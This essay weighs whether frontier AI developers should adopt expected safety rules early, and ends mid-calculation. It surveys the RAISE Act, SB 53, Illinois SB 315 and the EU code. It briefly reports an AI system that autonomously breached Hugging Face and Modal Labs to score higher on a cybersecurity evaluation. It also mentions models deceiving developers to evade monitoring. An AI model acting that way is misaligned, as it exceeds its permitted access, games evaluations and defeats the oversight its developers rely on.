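# Whether AI companies should adopt expected regulations and safety standards before the law requires them

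## What early adoption is and which rules it concerns

In the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), early adoption means following a safety rule or standard before it is legally binding. Anthropic did this in September 2023 when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the dangerous capabilities it would test its models for and the safeguards it would add if it found those capabilities. No law in the United States or the European Union required such a document at the time. OpenAI published a comparable document in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, and these documents are now usually called safety frameworks. By March 2026 they were common enough that New York's legislators wrote, in the final text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" them as an industry best practice.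 The act makes them compulsory for large developers from January 1, 2027.

The companies are mostly frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The law that applies to them is still developing. The United States has no federal statute on the safety of these models, although California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a state law, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. The EU has a general AI law and a separate code that fills in the details. Developers can therefore foresee many requirements well before they take effect. An expected rule is a requirement that is likely to become binding on a company but is not yet binding.

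Early adoption differs from ordinary compliance only in timing, so a practice stops being early adoption once the law requires it. For a large developer operating in California, publishing a safety framework became ordinary compliance in January 2026, when the state's SB 53 took effect. Hiring an independent auditor to check that the company follows its framework is still early adoption in the United States, because no state will require it until Illinois does in 2028.

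Lobbying is an attempt to change what a rule will be, whereas early adoption changes what the company itself does. Companies often do both. Anthropic, for example, has its own framework, and it also lobbied by publishing a Frontier Model Transparency Framework, which it offered to legislators as a model for state, federal or international law. But a company can also lobby for a rule it does not yet follow, or adopt a rule early even though it would rather not see it enacted.

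A company's house rules don't count as early adoption when no legislator is considering anything like them, and an expected rule can become a house rule if legislators drop it. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, found no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. A company that built a full shutdown mechanism in mid-2024 was preparing for an expected rule, but on that evidence a company that builds one today is following a house rule, even if the mechanism is sensible.

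### Four kinds of expected rule

A law that has passed but is not yet in force offers the most certainty. One example is SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Its duties to publish a framework and commission a yearly audit begin on January 1, 2028, so a developer that commissions an audit in 2027 is early by up to a year. Even a signed law can change before it takes effect. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025 and an amendment to it on March 27, 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed and replaced the entire original article.

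Bills and drafts are much less certain, and there are many of them. New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would require audits by state-licensed auditors and could limit the computing resources that AI companies use (StateScoop, *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety expert*, 2026). Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). That draft would also override, or "preempt", state AI laws. A bipartisan House draft would do the same for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A company cannot simply prepare for every proposal, since some of these drafts would cancel other rules it expects.

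Foreign law is in force in another jurisdiction but doesn't apply to the activity in question. The main example is the EU AI Act. An American developer that sells its models in Europe must obey the act there, which is ordinary compliance. It becomes an early adopter if it applies the European requirements to models it offers only outside Europe. Those requirements can differ substantially from the rules elsewhere. For example, the EU's code covers the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale, and CSIS found no counterpart in the state bills it examined.

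Technical standards and industry practices can also end up in law, as safety frameworks did. Sometimes a statute refers to them. The New York and Illinois acts, for example, require a developer to describe how its framework incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. A standard such as the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST, can thus gain some legal weight without any legislature voting on its contents.

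### The main instruments and their status

The table lists the texts that matter most for the rest of the discussion. Several are voluntary commitments, meaning public promises by companies, often made to a government, with no legal penalty for breaking the promise itself. The thresholds refer to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which is a rough measure of its capability.

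| Instrument | Date | Who is covered | Legal status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary AI commitments | 2023 | Companies that signed, for generative models more powerful than any then released | Voluntary |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | May 2024 | 20 companies that signed | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | June 2024 | Providers of models above 10²³ operations; heaviest duties above 10²⁵ or by designation | Binding, in force |
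| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | July 2025 | Providers that sign | Voluntary means of meeting the act's duties |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Binding, in force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 | Same thresholds as California | Passed; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
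| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Same thresholds as California | Passed; takes effect January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Voluntary |

According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the companies that made the 2023 commitments intended them to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" come into force. The text does not specify whether a state law such as SB 53 would end them. In Europe, the duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and under the AI Act as passed, the European Commission could begin in August 2026 to fine providers for breaching them.

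New York is already preparing to enforce its act. The state opened a registration portal for large developers in November 2026 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), and a week later the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

The Joint Commitment dates from September 29, 2026, when President Trump hosted the companies at the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It is "morally binding", a phrase that Duball uses in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* and that has no legal force. In early December, several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, made a new pledge by signing ten principles for responsible development (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from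 major frontier model developers*).

The European threshold covers many more models than the American ones. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026 and around fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. All of them would fall into the EU's strictest tier, but only the top three would fall under the state laws. CSIS concluded that those laws would in practice reach only OpenAI and xAI. This is probably an undercount, as Chip Dispatch names Anthropic among the companies that must register in New York.

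### What the rules typically require

CSIS compared nine texts: six state bills, the EU code, the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposal to legislators. It found that under all nine, the developer writes a safety framework, publishes it (with redactions if necessary), assesses the risks of its models, and takes measures to reduce those risks. Other requirements are common but do not appear in every text.

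The American laws center on the safety framework. In New York and Illinois it must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a capability dangerous, the safeguards those thresholds trigger, and the risks from using a model inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. Both states let the developer set its own thresholds, but they penalize a large developer that violates its own framework by up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, the maximum first penalty is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

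Both acts define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes everyday harms such as biased or false answers.

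Testing before release usually includes red-teaming, in which staff or outside experts try to make a model do something harmful. In the 2023 White House commitments, companies promised both internal and external red-teaming. Under the New York and Illinois acts, a large developer must publish a report by the time it releases a new model, summarizing its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. None of the three state laws sets a test result that a model must achieve before release. A bill in the New York State Senate would come closer by requiring the state to adopt minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. The American Enterprise Institute argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

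Developers send incident reports to the authorities when something has gone wrong, for example when a stolen model causes an injury, or when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours to report from when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, and 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. California normally allows 15 days, according to CSIS, and the EU code allows two to 15 days depending on the severity of the harm. A company that wants one procedure for all these jurisdictions has to build it around the shortest deadlines.

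A model's weights are the numerical parameters it acquires in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In the 2023 commitments, companies promised to restrict access to the weights to employees who need it for their work, set up a program against insider threats and keep the weights in a secure environment. The state laws require a developer to describe how it secures unreleased weights, but they don't prescribe any practices.

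Whistleblower protection lets employees report dangers or violations without retaliation. California and Illinois provide it, while the RAISE Act and the Seoul commitments do not. Illinois goes furthest, with an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates to the person who made the report. Its protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, though a separate state whistleblower law applies to other employees.

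Audits are the least settled item. An auditor checks whether the company has followed its rules, while an outside evaluator tests a model. Illinois requires annual audits from 2028. The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must not make payment depend on the findings. Neither California nor New York has a comparable requirement, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU code requires outside evaluation of models, but it exempts models similar to one already considered safe and providers that cannot find suitable experts.

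### What is in dispute

Companies sometimes act before the law requires them to, but people disagree about what this achieves, starting with whether it makes anyone safer. New York's legislators credited the major developers with voluntarily publishing frameworks, but found that not all developers gave the public consistent and sufficient information. If only the more careful companies adopt a rule early, the less careful ones may carry on as before.

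Company frameworks, state laws and the EU code are similar, which may be because early adoption spreads. CSIS offers another explanation, that many of the same companies, academics and civil society groups helped shape all of these texts at around the same time. If so, we can infer little from the similarity alone about the influence of any company that moved first.

People disagree about whether early adoption serves the public or the companies. CSIS observes that modest state bills close to existing industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed. Companies may have shown legislators what was workable, or they may have limited what legislators were willing to require. People also disagree about where voluntary measures should lead. In 2023 the White House called them "only a first step" toward binding obligations. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI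 Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the new pledge as a path toward self-regulation, in which the industry would set and enforce its own rules.

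## The argument for adopting rules early, and the objections to it

The argument for early adoption has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI models can do serious harm before a law requires safeguards against it.
2. Some companies already know what a sensible rule would require.
3. When companies follow such a rule, legislators see what is feasible, and the tests, auditors and trained staff that a law needs begin to exist.
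4. The cost to the company is bearable.
5. Therefore companies should follow the rule now.

Anthropic has made most of this argument in public. When it rewrote its safety framework, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped the original would force its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. It had also hoped that competitors would introduce similar policies, and that these policies would become industry standards or inform laws. It calls the effect on competitors a "race to the top", which its chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* as an attempt "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". On its policy page, Anthropic also says that risk governance should be "exportable", presumably so that others can copy it.

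*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made a more cautious case for early adoption. Its authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They wrote that self-regulation could help build "the infrastructure necessary for formal regulation", but that "self-regulation alone will likely be insufficient for frontier AI models".

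### Testing the premises

AI develops faster than governments make laws. The Illinois audit requirement, for example, takes effect about a year and a half after the governor signed it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow and points out that AI models could hardly program four years earlier but now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. Anderljung and colleagues add that dangerous capabilities can appear without warning and that models spread quickly. Within about a week of Meta's announcement of its LLaMa model in 2023, users had posted the weights on several websites, and passing a law after such a leak would not remove the copies.

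Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a real incident in which an AI system, acting autonomously to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, breached the AI companies Hugging Face and Modal Labs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the incident forced the company to pause its model training. The incident falls far short of the catastrophes that the state laws define, but it is the kind of event they were written to catch. The evidence on biological weapons is less clear. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not show that the risk is high, and a long laboratory trial that the company supported gave ambiguous results. The first premise therefore depends on the risk being serious, and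 someone who thinks it is tiny will reject the argument here.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue in *From Principles to Rules* that developers are best placed to invent safety practices. Developers employ many of the leading researchers, can give them unrestricted access to models, and have invented such practices before. OpenAI, for example, developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Regulators have less expertise and information. But the paper also warns that many safety practices are still immature and that a rigorous science of evaluation is a long way off.

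Anthropic's experience supports the warning. The capability levels in its 2023 framework were "far more ambiguous" than the company had expected, and sometimes it could not tell whether a model had crossed one. So companies know a good deal about what a developer should do (test, secure the weights, report failures) but much less about how much risk is too much. The second premise is sound for rules about procedure but weak for rules that would set a limit on risk.

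The third premise is that voluntary practices can become law. In the process Anderljung and colleagues describe, developers pilot a practice with academics and civil society, it becomes an accepted best practice, standards bodies write it into national and international standards, and it eventually becomes a legal requirement. EU product safety law has worked in a related way since the 1980s, relying on standards for the technical details. California enacted a law on safety frameworks two years after Anthropic published its first framework, though it is hard to say how much Anthropic's example mattered.

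Part of this premise holds even if no legislator copies anyone. Illinois developers will need auditors in 2028 who know how to check a safety framework, and few auditors will have done it unless some developers hire them sooner. Schuett and colleagues also think regulators find it much easier to judge whether a company's practice is adequate than to write the practice themselves, and regulators need existing practices to judge. A company that tests its models thoroughly but publishes nothing may make its own products safer, but legislators will learn very little from it.

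Anthropic says that it introduced its current main safeguards in May 2025 "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but it gives no figures to support this judgment. The safeguards include classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic is less confident about the future. It cites the research organization RAND, which considers its own highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it will probably require help from national security agencies. The cost premise is plausible for the rules passed so far, but it may fail for the stricter rules that more capable models would require.

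### Moral duty and self-interest

The moral case rests mainly on the possibility of harm. Anyone who exposes other people to a serious risk owes them reasonable precautions, even when no law requires them. The duty is heavy here because, as Schuett and colleagues point out, the harm falls partly on people outside the company and could exceed what the developer is able to pay in compensation. A company that also knows which precautions would help cannot use ignorance as an excuse. High cost weakens the duty, but perhaps only partly, since a developer that cannot afford to make a model safe can still decide not to release it.

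A company's reasons for following an expected rule early are mostly self-interested. It will have to comply anyway, and it may prefer to make its mistakes before there are fines. It may also hope that the final law will resemble what it already does. These reasons don't create a duty to comply early. At most, an expected rule is evidence that people outside the company consider a precaution reasonable.

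A company that adopts rules early can show legislators what works. This helps the public, but a duty to help is weaker than a duty not to harm, and the company also benefits if the law ends up matching its own practice.

A company's conduct after a bill fails gives outsiders better evidence of its motives than its conduct while the bill is still under consideration. When California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a developer that had built a shutdown mechanism only to prepare for the bill lost its reason to keep it, while a developer that had built one to prevent a disaster had as much reason as before.

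### Losing ground to careless competitors

A company that spends time and money on safety may fall behind one that doesn't, and the public could end up worse off if the careless company then leads the field. Anthropic warns in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies "would set the pace" and the careful ones could no longer do their safety research. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, applies the argument to countries. According to Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, he holds that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed "even by a month".

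The strength of this objection depends on how much a rule slows the company down. Publishing a framework, protecting employees who report dangers and filing incident reports take staff time, but they don't stop a training run. Anthropic was the first major developer to publish a framework, and three years later one of its critics, Karpf (2026), described it in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* as winning the AI race. One company's success does not prove that caution has no drawbacks, but it does show that adopting such rules early need not ruin a company.

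Companies that raise this objection also conveniently assume that they are among the careful ones and that the world is safer with them at the frontier. Any developer can believe this about itself, and the belief could excuse almost any shortcut. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses for safety and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen". For now, the objection justifies being wary of long delays, but it is a poor reason to put off testing or security.

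### Adopting a bad rule

An expected rule may be a mistake. Schuett and colleagues doubt that prescribing specific safety practices too soon would reduce risks to an acceptable level without also holding back good uses of the technology. They recommend that regulators start mostly with broad principles, such as a duty to keep risks acceptable, and become more specific as practices mature. They give the same advice for voluntary standards, which can also be too specific.

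The original version of Anthropic's framework required a full assessment of models every three months. According to Anthropic, this pushed its teams to run frequent evaluations when they should have been running more thorough ones and improving their methods, so in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months. It also removed a rule on how much computing power to use to draw out a model's abilities during tests, because such specific methods can go out of date.

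These examples support early adoption more than they undermine it. The company discovered the faults by trying the rules and corrected them after 13 months without having to ask a legislature. If California had written a three-month cycle into law in 2023, the faulty rule would have bound every large developer until the state amended the statute. A company can also follow a draft rule's purpose but depart from its details, as long as it explains the departure publicly.

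A company has no moral reason to adopt a rule that would make a model more dangerous, however likely the rule is to pass. Company practices can also become law even when they are bad, so a company that adopts a poor test early may help make it compulsory.

### The authority to decide public risk

Some critics question whether companies should choose their own rules, even if the rules are sensible. Karpf, responding to Amodei's call to slow down AI development, asks, "Should the AI industry be permitted to police and regulate itself?" One of Schuett and colleagues' reasons against relying on self-regulation is that frontier AI will probably transform society, so democratic governments should have a say in how companies develop and deploy it.

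Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, turned the objection into a test. He took six conditions for legitimate authority from political theory:

- **Legitimacy:** the people whom a decision binds can assess the reasons for it and could reasonably accept them.
- **Accountability:** an independent body can see what the decision-maker does, demand a justification and impose consequences.
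- **Corrigibility:** someone outside can correct, restrict or shut down the AI system.
- **Non-domination:** the people affected can challenge and overturn decisions.
- **Subsidiarity:** decisions are made at the lowest level that can make them well.
- **Resilience:** the arrangement keeps working when part of it fails.

Rost rated six arrangements on each condition as strong, adequate, strained or failing. Voluntary commitments by frontier developers came out worst. They failed on legitimacy, accountability, non-domination and resilience, and were strained on the other two. The EU AI Act was strained on three conditions and failed none. Rost's main complaint about the voluntary commitments is that they are circular, since the companies define the risks, choose the tests and interpret the results. When Anthropic revised its framework in May 2025, in ways that outside observers considered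 a weakening, no external body could object. (Anthropic's own change log records that this revision removed protection against sophisticated insiders from one of its security standards.)

The ratings are one analyst's judgments, and Rost offers the patterns in them as hypotheses. Still, the verdict on voluntary commitments is hard to dispute, because most of it follows from their being voluntary. But until a law takes effect, the company makes the decision rather than the public, whether or not it adopts the rule early, and a company that declines to adopt it usually publishes less about how it decides. Rost's findings are therefore a strong objection to voluntary rules as a permanent arrangement but only a weak one to using them in the interim.

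The force of the circularity charge depends partly on who wrote the rule. The charge fits a framework that a company designed for itself. It is much weaker if a developer voluntarily follows the Illinois audit requirement in 2027, because an elected legislature wrote that rule and an independent auditor would judge the result. The developer could still drop the audit at any time, so the accountability problem would remain. The law is starting to reduce that problem. From January 2027, New York can fine a large developer for violating its own framework, a consequence that Rost found missing.

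The objection keeps its full force only when a company uses its own rule to conclude that a risk to other people is worth taking, since a company needs nobody's permission to be more careful than the law demands. Anthropic says that its risk reports will give its reasoning on whether the risks of its models "are justified by their corresponding benefits to the world". Publishing that reasoning is better than keeping it private, but the people who would bear the risk have no say in the conclusion.

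### Rules that work alone and rules that need everyone

The last objection is that some rules achieve little unless every company follows them. The table shows which of the main rules this applies to.

| Rule | What it achieves if one company follows it | What depends on other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | The developer can find dangers in its own model before release | Little, unless a bad result means holding the model back |
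| Securing model weights | Thieves find it harder to copy that model | Thieves may steal a similar model elsewhere |
| Reporting incidents | Authorities learn about that company's failures | Authorities see patterns across the industry only if others report too |
| Delaying or pausing development | The company's own models pose no new risks for a while | Most of the benefit, if competitors will soon build similar models |

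Testing, security and reporting are worth doing even if other companies do not do them. Security becomes harder for a company to achieve alone as attackers get stronger. Anthropic notes that universal rules would make it easier, because companies under the same safety regime would not need to protect their model weights from one another.

If a developer pauses because it has found a fault in its own systems, the pause is useful whatever competitors do. Axios reports that Altman gave a different reason for slowing down, saying that companies may have to pace development to give society time "to harden" against new capabilities. If one company waits for that reason and another releases an equally capable model the next month, society gains only a month. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by carrying on regardless of what the others do, although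 all would be better off if they all stopped.

Anthropic rewrote its framework around this problem. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the old framework presented some of these recommendations as things Anthropic would do on its own. The two lists can differ widely. For models that could help experts develop new biological weapons, Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections to more kinds of misuse. It recommends that the industry protect such models well enough that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to get past the safeguards or steal the models.

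Between acting alone and waiting for everyone, a company can make a conditional promise. Anthropic makes three, the first two of which concern models that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- If it has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
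- If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument about their own, it will match their level of safety, and delay if it has to.
- If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

These promises don't cover a close race against a careless competitor, the case that worries people most. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in that case. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

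### Why companies ask for rules they do not follow

In 2026, company leaders and staff repeatedly asked governments for binding rules. In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Axios expected the proposal to revive accusations that Anthropic wants strict rules to protect its own dominance (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In July, employees of frontier developers published a letter urging the US government to help "buy time to address emerging risks". The letter has 1,386 signatures, according to Pielemeier's *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (2026). In September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably. These calls raise the question of why people who want a rule don't simply follow it.

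Some of those calling for rules can't adopt them on their own. The employees who signed the letter do not set their companies' policies, and one thing Anthropic wants is for a government agency to have the legal power to block a dangerous model, which no company can grant. The prisoner's dilemma is a fair reason for a company not to slow down alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build its successor. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already has a 14-day version in place, which suggests that two weeks is roughly the delay the company will accept alone.

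The other principles in that essay are harder to excuse on these grounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's, and pacing. All except pacing would be useful at a single company. The same goes for several requests by Anthropic's competitors. Pielemeier and colleagues found that OpenAI wants every state law to require independent audits and that Google favors annual audits by established firms. Neither needs a competitor's cooperation to hire an auditor. (Meta avoids the inconsistency, since it rejects review before release and does not mention external audits at all.)

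Anthropic's framework already commits it to a third-party review, about once a year, of whether it followed its main procedures. Its proposals for legislation include assigning assessors to companies at random, but under its own framework Anthropic chooses the outside experts who review its risk reports. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the choice. Anthropic could ask an independent organization to choose the experts now without giving competitors much of an advantage.

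## Choosing which expected rules to adopt, and what it costs to be early

American states have introduced hundreds of AI bills in the past few years, according to CSIS, so a company that decides to act early has to forecast which requirements will last. It then has to work out whether meeting them is cheaper now or later.

### Four rules that did not go as planned

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, was an early attempt to govern frontier models in the United States. According to *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper on how AI could lower the cost of regulation, the Biden administration also proposed regulations that would have made companies report the development of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and a company that had set up a process for those reports no longer needed it. But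 the threshold is still in use. CSIS found that most of the state bills rely on it and that the EU's negotiators treated it as a benchmark. A company that had learned to measure its training runs for the order could still use that work.

Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller ones. The bill's safety framework and whistleblower protections reappeared in SB 53, which he signed a year later, and New York adopted SB 1047's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. SB 1047 would also have required operators of computing clusters to check who their customers were, but none of the newer state texts that CSIS compared places duties on those operators. A developer that had prepared for the whole bill would have been able to use only some of that work.

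In Europe, the main change was a delay. Most of the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved that date to December 2, 2027. It also delayed the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year, to August 2, 2028. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the European Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when technical standards were ready, but legislators chose fixed dates. The delay did not affect the separate duties for general-purpose models.

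The same amendment changed some of the act's requirements. Companies originally had to ensure their staff understood AI well enough, and now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The amendment also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. A company that took the delay as a general retreat from regulation would have missed the new ban.

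Colorado went furthest in replacing the rules companies had prepared for. Its 2024 AI Act would have required risk-management programs and yearly impact assessments for AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. The start date was delayed from February to June 30, 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Elon Musk's xAI and the US Department of Justice challenged the law in court, and on April 27, 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower law to replace it.

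Colorado's new law applies from January 1, 2027. Its main duties, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), are that companies must tell people when they use an automated decision-making system, explain the system's role within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone, and offer a human review on request. They no longer need risk-management programs or impact assessments.

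Companies that prepared for Colorado's first AI law can still use some of that work under its replacement. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* suggests that companies keep an inventory of their AI systems to help them give the notices the new law requires, and a company that had begun its impact assessments under the first law would already have one. Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026) is therefore a little too harsh when it tells these businesses that they prepared for "the wrong thing". The date the new law takes effect is also uncertain, because xAI's lawsuit could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

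People remember these four cases partly because they went wrong, so they are not a fair sample for estimating how likely a typical bill is to pass. Over the same period, California, New York and Illinois enacted their frontier laws, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule. The four cases do show that provisions of the same rule can have quite different outcomes, and that a new president, a veto, unfinished standards or a lawsuit can each threaten a rule.

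### Choosing provisions instead of whole bills

A company can therefore make better forecasts by looking at provisions rather than at whole bills. The method has three steps:

1. Split each law, bill and code into its separate requirements.
2. For each requirement, record which jurisdictions have enacted it, which are considering it, and which have dropped it.
3. Adopt first the requirements that recur in enacted law, and be slower to adopt those that appear only in drafts.

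The table applies the first two steps to part of CSIS's comparison. It leaves out the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposal, which are not laws or bills, and SB 1047, which was vetoed.

| Requirement | Enacted state laws (California, New York, Illinois) | State bills (Michigan, Massachusetts) | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework, with risk assessment and mitigation | All three | Both | Yes |
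| Security against theft or unauthorized access | All three | Both | Yes |
| Incident reports by a deadline | All three | Massachusetts | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | California and Illinois | Both | Yes |
| Mandatory outside audit or evaluation | Illinois | Michigan | Yes, with exemptions |
| Full shutdown mechanism | None | Not in Michigan's | No |

The law already requires large developers in California to do what the top rows of the table describe. Those rows are more useful to a developer with yearly revenue below $500 million, which the state laws mostly don't cover. If it expects to grow past that threshold, or fears that legislators will lower it, the table suggests starting with a published framework and better security.

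Large developers have more to decide about the rules in the middle rows of the table. New York's legislators removed whistleblower protection from the RAISE Act, but the other jurisdictions in the table have it or propose it. CSIS notes that safety researchers commonly regard it as highly effective and cheap. A developer has little reason to offer it only in the states that require it.

Outside audits are harder to decide on. California's legislators added them to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed them before the final text, and New York's removed them from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. Illinois kept them and has signed the requirement into law, while CSIS thinks Michigan may not keep them. This record makes audit requirements in other states look doubtful, but a large developer that does business in Illinois already knows it will face one, which matters more to its decision than the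 unsuccessful drafts elsewhere.

Where jurisdictions agree on a requirement but differ on the details, the strictest version is sometimes cheap enough to adopt everywhere. Most of the texts that CSIS compared require developers to keep compliance records until five years after a model goes out of use, while the EU AI Act requires ten years. Storing documents for longer costs little. The EU's longer list of risks, which includes violations of fundamental rights, would take much more work to cover outside Europe.

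Five jurisdictions with the same requirement are weaker evidence than they seem, because jurisdictions do not act independently and a change in the political mood could affect all five. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces Colorado's retreat to worries about overregulation, which also appeared in the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay. CSIS suspects a "lock-in effect" among the frontier bills, because those in New York and Massachusetts moved quickly towards SB 53 once California had settled on a text.

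Federal preemption would be the most sweeping change of this kind, but the House draft that would preempt state laws contains the same core requirements for frontier developers as those laws, according to CSIS. If Congress passed a similar bill, developers would probably still have to publish a safety framework. Because both supporters and opponents of state regulation accept that requirement, it is one of the safest for a company to predict.

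The method can also be tried on California's and Colorado's rules on automated decisions, which both take effect on January 1, 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them. Both cover lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, and both require a notice before the company uses the system. Colorado's rules apply if the system materially influences the decision, while California's apply only if it substantially replaces human judgment. California lets businesses offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. A company that operates in both states could use Colorado's broader test to list its systems and build a single process for human review, but it would still need a longer notice for Californians.

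The method ranks requirements by how likely they are to become law, not by how much harm they would prevent. CSIS calls the measures in its top rows a "minimum common denominator". An early version of the RAISE Act would have forbidden developers to deploy a model whose risk was too high, but legislators removed that provision, so it would rank near the bottom. Anthropic nevertheless withheld its Mythos model from general release in April 2026 because it could find security vulnerabilities. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled that decision. A company that chose its safeguards only by their chance of becoming law would have had no reason to withhold the model.

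### A break-even calculation

Once a company has a rough idea of how likely a requirement is, it can compare the cost of acting early with the cost of waiting. The following example uses invented figures.

Suppose that a developer can comply with an expected rule now for $20 million. If it waits and the rule takes effect, it will have to comply in a hurry for $50 million. If the rule never takes effect, waiting costs nothing. The final text will probably differ from the draft, so assume that whenever the rule takes effect, a developer that complied early must spend another $8 million on changes. Let *p* be the probability that the rule takes effect. In millions of dollars, the expected costs are:

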